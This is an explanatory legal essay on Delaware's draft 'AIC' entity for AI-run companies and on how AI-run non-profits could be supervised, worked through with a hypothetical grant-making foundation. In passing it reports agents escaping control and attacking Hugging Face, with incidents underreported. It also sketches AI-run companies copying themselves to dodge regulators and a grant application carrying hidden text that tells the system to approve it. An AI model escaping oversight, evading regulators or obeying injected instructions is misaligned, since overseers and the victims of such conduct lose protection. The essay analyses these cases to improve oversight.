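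An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this. A company that owns an AIC automatically stops being its member if the company dissolves or goes bankrupt. Ordinary LLC law often allows 90 days to find a new member, but the draft allows none.

These rules block the simplest ways to build a company that nobody owns. The founder cannot withdraw and leave the AIC without a member, and two AICs cannot own each other. But the member may be an ordinary LLC, and Bayern's techniques might produce an LLC controlled by a program. The draft would still require one human, the "member representative", to act for the member, but it gives the representative no stated duties to the AIC and no liability for what the AIC does. The state committee that approves AICs could refuse an applicant whose member is such an LLC, though no clause expressly tells it to.

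### Capital and liability

The draft protects the owner of an AIC much as LLC law protects the owners of an LLC. Owning an AIC does not by itself make the owner liable for the company's debts.

In return, the AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash. The draft doesn't specify the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. If the AIC falls short, the owner must add money, and the AIC's creditors may enforce that duty.

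The owner loses its protection from liability if it used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "wilful" to include someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The owner is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

Under the draft, a victim may argue that an AIC was merely its owner's instrument or agent only if the AIC was short of capital when it caused the harm. The victim would presumably still have to prove that claim.

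### What the software is presumed to know

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent intended every act it took or directed, and any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from the structure, abilities, and training of the AI Agent".

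Suppose an AIC's system tells a charity that it is certain to receive a grant, although the grant criteria exclude it, and the charity hires a teacher as a result. To prove fraud, the charity would normally have to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false and meant the charity to rely on it. Under the draft, a court would presume both unless the AIC proved otherwise. The draft does not specify what evidence would be enough. Read literally, the presumption of knowledge is also very broad, because a large language model may be able to derive very many facts from its training.

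The manager must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The draft does not require a record to give reasons, so an entry with only a grant applicant's name, a date and the word "refused" might comply. During the trial, however, "record" includes everything the agent receives as input or creates as output. The owner must keep these records for at least two years after it leaves the trial.

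### Does the AI manager owe fiduciary duties?

Under the draft, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The draft has no matching provision for the manager, who is "an agent of the AIC" and must follow the operating agreement and the statute.

A lawyer could still argue that the manager owes fiduciary duties, because human agents owe them to their principals under general law, and the draft keeps general principles of law and equity that are consistent with its provisions. An opponent would reply that the drafters gave a duty to the member but not to the manager, presumably on purpose. Each side could draw a little support from the definitions, which count an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to the manager.

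Even if the manager owed such duties, enforcing them would achieve little. A court can order a disloyal human manager to pay damages or give up her profits, but the AI agent owns nothing. Only the member may sue on the AIC's behalf, and the member's practical remedy is to replace the software.

The draft therefore places fiduciary duties on an AIC's owner, even if the owner makes none of the daily decisions. In an ordinary corporation, the people who make the decisions owe these duties, and a small shareholder generally owes none. The draft's rule makes clear who is at fault when poor supervision harms someone, but only the AIC can sue for a breach, and only the owner can bring a case in its name. An owner is unlikely to sue itself, though a creditor might persuade a court to appoint a receiver once the AIC had dissolved.

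### A trial lasting 30 months

AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state may exempt participants from some of its rules. The trial would run for 30 months. Each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months of registering its AIC, and the act would expire 36 months after it became law.

A committee would admit participants. Its ten voting members would be the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers, two people with experience of AI, and two others whom the Secretary chooses. A decision would require six votes. Six members would be appointees whom the governor or the Secretary could dismiss at any time. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

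The committee normally has 30 days to decide on an application. An applicant may ask to be exempt from particular Delaware rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can veto the exemption. Nobody can appeal against the committee's decision to accept or refuse an applicant. Delaware's Court of Chancery would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions, and appeals from that court go to the state's Supreme Court. The Chief Justice might therefore hear a case about a company that he or his delegate had voted to approve.

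The public would see little of what companies report to the state, because the records they submit are exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn (2026) raises this as a question of transparency in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. If an AIC made bad grants for a year, a newspaper could not use that law to obtain its reports. The state may share the records with other agencies. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional.

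### A foundation that owns an AIC

The draft allows an AIC to have any lawful purpose except banking, "regardless of whether for profit". It does not mention charities again. The example foundation, assumed here to be a Delaware nonstock corporation, could probably be a member, because the draft refers to a "Delaware corporation" without excluding nonstock ones. A charity incorporated in Ohio could not be a member, but it could set up a Delaware subsidiary that qualified.

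Nobody has formed an AIC, so this example is inferred from the text. Suppose the foundation creates Reading Grants AIC to make its sixty smallest grants, worth $10,000 each. Two of the three directors vote for the plan, and the committee approves it. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $100,000. The foundation contributes $800,000, which covers $600,000 of grants, $50,000 of running costs, the minimum capital and a $50,000 margin.

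The AI agent chooses the grants, while the foundation's directors choose the agent, write the AIC's purpose and operating agreement, and may dissolve the company whenever they like. They should also reserve the right to amend the operating agreement, because the draft allows amendment "at any time" but leaves the method to the agreement.

A board can delegate to a person or a company but not to a program. The AIC solves this problem because it is a company. The directors would still have a duty to supervise, however. They would have put the foundation's money into a subsidiary, and a court would probably expect them to read its reports and act on warnings, as the court in *Stern* expected of the hospital trustees.

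The trial's rules would also let an AIC test its service only on other organisations, because the draft's definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. So Reading Grants AIC could fund a literacy charity but not award a scholarship to a student. Before dealing with an applicant, it would have to give its registration number and explain that the test is temporary, when it will end, and how to complain. It would also have to tell the applicant that Delaware does not endorse the service.

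The AIC pays for errors from its own assets, which came from the foundation. A narrow stated purpose can help protect those assets, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings. If the filed purpose is "grants of up to $10,000 to US public charities that teach reading", an applicant would find it hard to claim that it relied on a promise of $250,000. In an ordinary foundation, such a limit might appear only in minutes that no applicant has read. But a narrow purpose also creates a risk for the foundation, which may be liable if it allows the system to act outside that purpose.

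| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss at first | Might the foundation have to pay more? |
|---|---|---|
| The system pays $10,000 to a charity that has closed | The AIC | Only if the loss leaves the AIC short of capital |
| The system promises $250,000 to a charity, which spends money in reliance on it | Uncertain, because the charity is treated as knowing the $10,000 limit | Yes, if the foundation should have known of such promises and allowed them |
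| The foundation uses the AIC to make payments that break the law | The AIC | Yes, if the foundation should have known that the law prohibits such payments |
| The AIC causes harm while it is short of capital | The AIC | Yes, if a court finds that the AIC was the foundation's instrument or agent |

The duty to add capital could cost the foundation more than any of the cases in the table. Suppose the AIC has paid its running costs and promised all sixty grants, but has not sent out any of the grant money. It has $750,000 in assets and owes $600,000. Then somebody sues it for $200,000. If the accounts include the whole claim, the AIC needs more than $900,000 in assets to cover $800,000 in liabilities and the $100,000 minimum, so the foundation has to add just over $150,000.

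By the same calculation, a successful $5 million claim would require the foundation to add about $4.95 million, nearly a tenth of its endowment. On that reading, the owner guarantees the AIC's debts, and the liability shield is worth very little. But another section of the draft protects the owner from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two. The drafters probably meant the shield to prevail, but a charity's lawyer would want this clarified before the bill became law.

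**Where leftover assets go.** When an AIC closes, it pays its creditors and then gives whatever is left to its member. For Reading Grants AIC this is harmless, because the money returns to a foundation that is forbidden to distribute profits. Either the member or the AI agent may also decide at any time to pay the AIC's money to the member, if the AIC keeps enough capital.

The same clauses would let a commercial owner treat a "not for profit" AIC as an ordinary investment. The owner could fund the AIC to run a food bank and collect donations, then take out the surplus at the end of the year. The owner could also amend the AIC's stated purpose or sell the company to another eligible owner. The draft has no equivalent of the non-distribution constraint, so whether an AIC stays charitable depends entirely on who owns it.

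**Tax treatment.** The draft classifies an AIC as a partnership for Delaware tax purposes, which is odd for a company that may have only one owner. Each AIC would also pay the state $1,000 a year, with no exemption for charities. Delaware's classification would not determine the company's federal tax treatment. The general federal rules normally treat a business entity that has one owner and is not a corporation as part of its owner, unless it elects otherwise. The IRS has not had to apply those rules to AICs.

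If it did apply them, Reading Grants AIC would need no exemption of its own, because its grants would count as the foundation's. The foundation would have to report them all on its tax return, and the officer who signed it would be vouching for decisions the software had made. A payment for a non-charitable purpose could lead to taxes on the foundation or endanger its exemption. The AIC's liability shield would not protect the foundation, because for tax purposes the foundation would have made the payment.

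Applying for a separate exemption looks harder. The IRS requires a charity's founding documents to contain certain provisions, including one dedicating its assets to charitable purposes. The draft allows an AIC's certificate to contain only a short list of items, such as its name, member and purpose. The foundation could put the missing provisions in the operating agreement, but could later amend it. A law written for charities would let an AIC make such provisions permanent.

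The AIC would also have difficulty opening a bank account, because the bank would ask which human controls it, and its certificate lists an AI agent as its manager. The foundation might name its own president, since she could replace the agent, but it is doubtful that this power amounts to control of the AIC's daily business.

A founder who wanted to avoid human directors might give all the powers of the foundation's board to Reading Grants AIC, instead of to an ordinary LLC that the foundation owned. The AI agent would then supervise itself by exercising the owner's rights. The draft prevents one AIC from owning another, but it doesn't clearly forbid an AIC from controlling the organisation that owns it. The committee could refuse to admit the foundation, and a court might strike down the arrangement.

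### Who is behind the draft?

A Delaware committee that had studied business uses of AI proposed the legislation in June 2026. According to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware, the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards Layton & Finger. He compared the liability shield to that of any LLC. When asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it could but doubted that any company would try.

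Delaware's private partner is Norm Ai, a company whose products turn laws and regulations into instructions for AI systems. Its founder, John Nay, and Delaware's Secretary of State announced the plan in a *Fortune* commentary, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). According to the commentary, Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. That is a large role for a company that could sell services to AICs, but no published account credits Norm Ai with writing the bill. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reported in September that the state declined to tell a reporter whether it was paying the company.

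Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. In April, Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!" when the billionaire Mark Cuban called for a state to let people form companies with an AI agent.

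On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about the proposal. Comer was concerned that putting an AI system in charge could protect owners and investors from liability. He asked for details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do on AI. The state's only reported reply was that the governor's office was reviewing the letter (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

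According to Quinn, no legislator had introduced the draft proposal as of 19 November. Lawmakers expect to consider it after they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax and fees, it needs approval from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Would a new legal person help the victims?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law provides, and that giving them a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

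This argument is strongest for software with no identifiable operator and much weaker for an organisation that already exists. If the example foundation uses an AI system to make grants today, a wronged applicant can sue the foundation and, if she wins, collect from its $50 million. If the foundation moves the system into an AIC with $800,000, she can collect from that sum but can reach the rest of the endowment only through the exceptions or the disputed duty to add capital.

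Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, made a similar objection to AI personality in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, a 2020 article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, he accepted that most legal systems could create a new category of legal person for AI, but argued that they should not. When AI does harm, a manufacturer, owner or user can usually be held responsible under existing law. Making the AI system responsible would shift blame away from them and encourage them to move their risks onto it. Chesterman also rejected the argument that AI systems will deserve personality as they become more like humans, because the law has never required corporations to resemble humans.

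Defenders of the draft could answer that it gives legal personhood to a company with an owner and some capital, not to the AI system, and that legislatures have done this for businesses since the nineteenth century. But Chesterman's point about moving risks applies almost as well to a thinly funded company as to a robot, so the amount of capital the law requires matters more than what the legal person is called. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot.

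Two other professors quoted by WHYY were critical. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the scheme "a solution in search of a problem", and Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan to deal with the harm that AI-governed companies might cause. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought it would be irresponsible for a state that depends on company registrations to ignore the subject. Patibanda-Sanchez denied that the aim was to shield anyone and said the state wanted to define who is liable.

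An existing charity could get most of the benefits of an AIC by using the software under a human president. The main added benefit of an AIC would be to limit how much of the charity's endowment a faulty system could lose, and an ordinary subsidiary LLC already offers similar protection.

### A-corps and digital keys

A different proposal starts from the problem of identifying which AI system did something. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (*How to Count AIs*, 2026) point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split into swarms and disappear within minutes. If one of 17 temporary copies commits a crime, a court may be unable to tell which copy did it, or whether the copies count as one agent or 17.

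They argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity links each act to a human who could have prevented it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that penalties fall on the agent that misbehaved. In their example, punishing Anna whenever she or her twin Betty misbehaves will never deter Betty if Betty does not care about Anna.

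One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it, and a public register would name them. AI systems would run it, and control would come from a secret digital key instead of a board and officers. The owners would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, a foundation's manager might let one system read applications and another pay grants of up to $10,000. A bank would check the permission before releasing any money. Only acts with a valid permission would have legal effect, and they would always count as acts of the A-corp.

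A digital permission that the bank checks can stop a payment that exceeds the system's limit. This is an advantage over the Delaware draft, which relies on the manager to record its actions, because a record can show the breach only afterwards. The permission would also spare applicants from arguing about whether a system had authority.

Arbel and colleagues expect "thick" identity to emerge from incentives. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would guard its resources and share control only with systems whose goals matched theirs. Those in charge would also avoid breaking the law, because damages would use up the A-corp's resources. A-corps that gave power to the wrong systems would lose money and eventually fail.

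That last step depends on competition, and an endowed foundation faces almost none. If its systems worked against each other and chose poor grants, the foundation would still survive on income from its endowment. The threat of damages would also have less effect on a foundation that expects few lawsuits. The theory may work for a business that has to win customers, but it gives little reason to expect a rich charity to become well organised on its own.

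Ownership is another difficulty, because the example foundation has no human owners. It could own an A-corp, but anyone looking for the human responsible would find only a corporation that nobody owns. A version for charities would have to name the directors instead of owners and decide when they were answerable for the system's acts. For businesses, Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability by default, with the existing exceptions for misconduct. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners needed a stronger incentive.

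### Companies that copy themselves

Any law that punishes the company has a problem, because software can be copied. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs call companies with no human in charge "M-corps", short for machine corporations. In a paper covered by Markovic (2026) in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, they imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

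This extends LoPucki's point about copies in several jurisdictions, which *Human Indignity* (2018) also quotes. Hoel and Aguirre share LoPucki's worry that prison cannot deter software. An M-corp faces only a fine or dissolution, so it will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

Copying also reduces the fine the state can collect. Suppose a company would earn $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 10 per cent chance of a $15 million fine. The expected fine is $1.5 million, so it is cheaper to obey. But if the company holds only $2 million and its sister companies hold the rest, the state can collect at most $2 million. The expected fine falls to $200,000, so breaking the rule is profitable on average.

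An AI-run charity would have no owner to enrich, but it might still treat fines as a cost of pursuing its purpose. For example, a system told to protect animals could decide that trespassing was worth the fines. The threat of prison deters human campaigners from some of this lawbreaking, and they may also have scruples that the system lacks.

Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would also create a national register showing which human supervises each AI agent, and ban AI systems from reasoning in ways that humans cannot follow. Markovic notes that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. This gap is serious because some professional directors have held thousands of posts at once. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one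 state or country could restrict companies formed elsewhere.

Delaware's draft would make copying difficult inside the trial. Each new service would need a separate application, each AIC would need its own capital, and an AIC could not own another AIC. The applicant would also have to swear that it can shut the agent down. But these rules apply to the company, and nothing in company law prevents someone from running the same software through an ordinary LLC in another state. The draft's "member representative" would not satisfy Hoel and Aguirre either, because that person would not need to have real control.

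Delaware and Argentina are both considering the idea. Markovic reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026. If several governments compete for such companies, any one of them will find it hard to keep a rule requiring a human in control.

### States that refuse AI personality

Some American states have instead prohibited AI personhood. Markovic counts at least four. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws group AI with things such as animals and natural features, for which campaigners elsewhere have sought legal personhood. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with its narrower definition of "person".

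These laws would probably not stop an AI-run company, for the same reason that Tennessee's would not obviously stop Bayern's LLCs. A Delaware AIC could sign a lease in Idaho in its own name without Idaho having to give its manager any legal status.

Ohio's House Bill 469 and the similar Missouri bill would bar AI systems from management posts. An AIC must have an AI manager, so no AIC could be formed in either state under such a law, although one formed in Delaware might escape it through the internal affairs doctrine. The Ohio bill was still in committee in April 2026 and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year.

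California has restricted a defence in AI cases without addressing legal personality. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. If the example foundation used an AI system directly and wronged a Californian applicant, it could not use that defence. But if Reading Grants AIC had made the decision, the foundation might still argue that a separate company was responsible, which the California rule does not obviously prevent. A state that adopted both laws would therefore need to decide whether an AIC's owner counts as a user of its AI agent.

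## Who could stop an AI-run non-profit that went wrong?

In the United States, an AI-run non-profit's own directors and the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, are best placed to stop it. The directors can switch the AI off within minutes, but only if they notice the problem. The attorney general can ask a court to remove the directors or close the organisation, but has few staff for this work and usually relies on complaints. If the non-profit has no members, there may be nobody else with a clear right to act.

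### Checks that shareholders provide

| Check | Business with public shareholders | The example foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders can replace the board | The directors choose their own successors |
| Lawsuits | Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf | A director or the attorney general may sue; donors and applicants usually cannot |
| Takeover | A bidder can buy control and dismiss the managers | There are no shares to buy |
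| Falling share price | Everyone sees it at once | Nothing comparable |
| Outside finance | Lenders and investors can refuse new money | The endowment pays the bills |
| State supervision | The state mostly leaves bad management to shareholders | The attorney general supervises charitable assets |

Of the checks that a non-profit lacks, the share price may be the most serious loss when software is in charge, because it works even if nobody understands the software. An investor who sees sales fall can sell her shares without knowing what the system did wrong, but someone who suspects the example foundation of making bad grants has to investigate the grants.

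### Who can go to court

A court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which is the right to bring that case. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises non-profits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The example foundation would answer to both attorneys general if it were a Delaware corporation with an office in Los Angeles.

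A director's right to sue depends on the state. California lets any director or officer of a charity sue over a breach of its charitable trust. But in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that being a director of a business corporation does not by itself give someone the right to sue on its behalf. Ben, one of the example foundation's directors, might still be able to sue in Delaware. If a foundation has no members, the state's default rule treats its directors as members, and members can sue.

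Donors generally have no standing to enforce the terms of a gift unless they reserved that right. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), Connecticut's highest court ruled that a donor could not sue over scholarship money that had supported nursing students until the university closed its nursing school. But in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital* (2001), a New York appeals court let a donor's widow sue to enforce the terms of his gift to an alcoholism centre. A founder who plans to put software in charge should therefore reserve a right of enforcement in the gift agreement and name someone to exercise it after her death.

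An applicant whom the non-profit turns down can normally only complain. California's attorney general may let a private person sue in the state's name, but the applicant would first have to persuade the attorney general that the case was worth bringing.

### From inquiry to dissolution

The mildest remedy is an inquiry. The attorney general writes to the charity to ask for documents and can subpoena them. The charity-law specialist Cindy Lott said in an interview published by Nonprofit Quarterly that regulators hope to settle many problems with a few calls or letters.

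If that fails, the attorney general can ask a court to remove directors. A California court may remove them for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and may bar them from returning. Removing the directors would leave the software running, so the order should also require their successors to suspend it.

A court can go further and appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the organisation and its money. At an AI-run foundation, the receiver would need the AI system's passwords as well as access to the bank accounts. She might also find that nobody left at the foundation knew how to process an application by hand.

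Under the doctrine of cy pres, a court can redirect a charity's assets to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable. A court would not normally do this just because an AI system had chosen bad grants, since better management could still achieve the original purpose.

The last resort is dissolution. Delaware's Court of Chancery can revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers if the attorney general requests it. The Donald J. Trump Foundation agreed to dissolve in 2018 after New York's attorney general sued it, and its remaining money went to other charities. The same office sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association in 2020, but a judge rejected dissolution in 2022. The case continued, and in 2024 a jury found the association's former chief executive liable for millions of dollars.

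### How many people are watching

In a survey from the mid-2010s, state offices in 48 jurisdictions had a total of about 355 lawyers and other staff overseeing charities. Nearly a third of the jurisdictions had less than one full-time position. The federal government now counts about 1.9 million tax-exempt organizations, or more than 5,000 for each of those staff members. This ratio is rough because the staff figure is old and some tax-exempt organizations, such as trade associations, are not charities.

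In 23 states, the attorney general shares the regulation of charities' fundraising with another office, usually the Secretary of State, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's chapter *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (2021). Regulators have so few staff that they rely on tips from charities' employees, directors and donors, and from the press. An AI-run foundation may have no employees to report anything.

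The IRS has more staff but broader responsibilities. Its exempt organisations office had 868 staff in fiscal year 2025, including people who had already agreed to leave, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The wider division has lost about 32 per cent of its workforce since January 2025.

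In 2013 the IRS examined about 0.7 per cent of exempt organisations' returns. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, found that examinations of the main returns rose by 33 per cent in fiscal year 2025. But multiplying the firm's yearly percentages together gives a 2025 total of only about a third of the 2016 level, so the audit rate is probably well below half a per cent. The IRS looks for signs of risk when choosing returns, but if it chose at random and examined half a per cent a year, a charity would expect an audit once in 200 years. These figures leave out Form 990-PF, the return that private foundations file.

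The IRS rarely revokes a charity's tax exemption because of how the charity behaved. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS revoked 44 exemptions after examinations, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Another 56,932 organisations lost theirs automatically because they had not filed for three years. A foundation whose software prepares every return on time is unlikely to lose its exemption that way.

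An audit might not reveal much about an AI system's decisions either. The IRS may request documents such as board and committee minutes, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*. But if the software chose the grants, the minutes may record only that the directors approved them.

### Penalty taxes and software

Federal law also taxes insiders who take advantage of a charity. The rules for private foundations forbid most dealings between the foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. Insiders include directors, officers, large donors, their close relatives and companies they control. An insider who breaks this self-dealing rule owes 10 per cent of the amount involved for each year until she undoes the transaction, and 200 per cent if she fails to undo it in time.

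Public charities may deal with insiders at a fair price. If an insider receives more than that, she owes a tax of 25 per cent of the excess, and 200 per cent if she does not repay the excess in time.

Suppose Ben owns the company that supplies the example foundation's AI system, and the system renews its own contract for $300,000 when a fair price is $100,000. If the foundation were a public charity, the first tax would be $50,000, based on the $200,000 excess. As a private foundation, it probably should not have bought the software from Ben's company at all, so the 10 per cent tax would apply to the whole $300,000. These taxes work as well against an AI-run charity as against any other, because whoever received the money pays them.

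A manager who knowingly approves self-dealing owes a tax of 5 per cent of the amount involved, and one who knowingly approves an excess benefit owes 10 per cent of the excess. Each tax is capped at $20,000 per transaction. Only directors, officers, trustees and individuals with similar powers or responsibility count as managers, so the software does not. Under Treasury regulations, "knowing" does not mean having reason to know. If Ana, the foundation's president, never saw the renewal, she did not knowingly approve it. A manager who leaves everything to the system can therefore owe nothing, while one who reads the contract and misjudges it can owe the tax.

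If the money goes to a stranger, there may be no insider to tax. A private foundation that does not supervise how a recipient spends a grant owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant, unless the recipient is a public charity. The foundation pays this tax from its funds, so it mostly hurts the people its grants were meant to help. Congress could instead tax managers who fail to take reasonable steps to supervise an AI system, but this would expose unpaid directors to more risk and might discourage some from serving.

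### OpenAI and its two attorneys general

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a useful test of state supervision because two attorneys general have spent unusual effort on its foundation. Humans run OpenAI, so the case provides little evidence about AI executives.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to change the plan. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, but its control comes from a special class of stock. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation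 could sell its entire 26 per cent and still choose the company's board.

In October 2025 both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

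The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave the office rights that most charity regulators lack. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission. Its board members must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. If the attorney general hires experts to review a major change, the foundation pays for them, which partly solves the staffing problem.

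Critics doubted that these conditions would be enough. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year after the agreement, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review. The second director to serve only the foundation, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline.

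Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over OpenAI's mission and lost (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

The conditions were tested in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The foundation's power to halt releases could not prevent the attack because OpenAI was still testing the models. The safety committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but part-time directors cannot act on an escape that the engineers have missed.

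California served a subpoena on 30 September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware had served its own by early November. On 16 November Bonta sued the foundation and the company. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

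OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As of early December, no court had ruled on the allegations.

Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law. He wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It might count many more violations, such as one for each misled customer, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

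Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, even though Bonta's office already had an agreement with the foundation and a right to regular meetings. The example foundation has no such agreement, and its failures would be much harder to notice.

### Tracing a failure at the example foundation

Suppose the example foundation lets its AI executive award up to $10,000 at a time but sets no limit on repeat grants. In January a fraudster applies on behalf of Bright Pages, a charity that has a website and a tax exemption but runs no programmes. The system finds the name on the IRS's public list of tax-exempt organisations and pays $10,000. Bright Pages applies again every month, and the system pays on the first of each month.

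The table assumes that the foundation files its tax return on time and that the attorney general takes six months after a complaint to get a court order.

| Who might notice or act | When | Paid to Bright Pages by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she looks into the first award | January | $10,000 |
| The directors, if they read the list at their quarterly meeting | End of March | $30,000 |
| The foundation's accountant, while closing the year's books | January of the second year | $130,000 |
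| A journalist or refused applicant who reads the tax return | Mid-May of the second year | $170,000 |
| The attorney general, after that reader complains | Mid-November of the second year | $230,000 |
| The IRS | Perhaps never | Unknown |

Ana has the best chance of noticing. If the system makes six small grants a month, including the one to Bright Pages, and she checks two at random, she has a one-in-three chance of picking that grant each month. Her chance of picking it at least once in six months is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91 per cent. She has to do more than repeat the system's check of the IRS list, but a telephone call to a school where Bright Pages supposedly teaches would be enough.

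The accountant is less likely to catch it, because each payment matches an approved grant to a registered charity. Outsiders have to wait for Form 990-PF, which lists every recipient but is not due until May of the following year, or November if the foundation gets an extension.

Once Ana or another director knows, they can switch the system off and tell the bank the same day. The attorney general would normally need a court order to stop the payments, but could also pursue Bright Pages, which is itself subject to charity law. Recovering the money may be harder, since the fraudster may have spent it.

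The insider taxes would not help, because the fraudster is a stranger. If Ben were behind Bright Pages, he would owe those taxes, but he would also have a reason to keep the other directors from investigating. The third director might then have to sue.

**Logs** would make the investigation faster. They could show that the system had relied on the IRS list alone, which other grants it had approved in the same way, and whether someone had changed its criteria. They might also show that the application contained hidden text telling the system to approve it. But the fraud could continue for years if nobody read the logs. An automatic alert for new charities or repeat recipients would flag Bright Pages sooner. Counting all payments to one recipient together, as the model delegation requires, would work even better, because Ana would have to approve the second grant. To avoid her review, the fraudster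 would need a new shell charity for each $10,000.

**A suspension power** would matter most if the directors were inattentive or dishonest. The founder could give an accounting firm or another charity the right to freeze new payments for 30 days at a time, and instruct the bank to obey. If the reader who spotted the problem in mid-May told that firm, a single freeze would stop only the June payment of $10,000. Renewing the freeze until the court acted in mid-November would stop all six payments due by then, a total of $60,000. Honest charities would also have to wait for their money, so the firm should have to explain the freeze to the board and lift it if the suspicion proves wrong.

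### A regulator with its own powers

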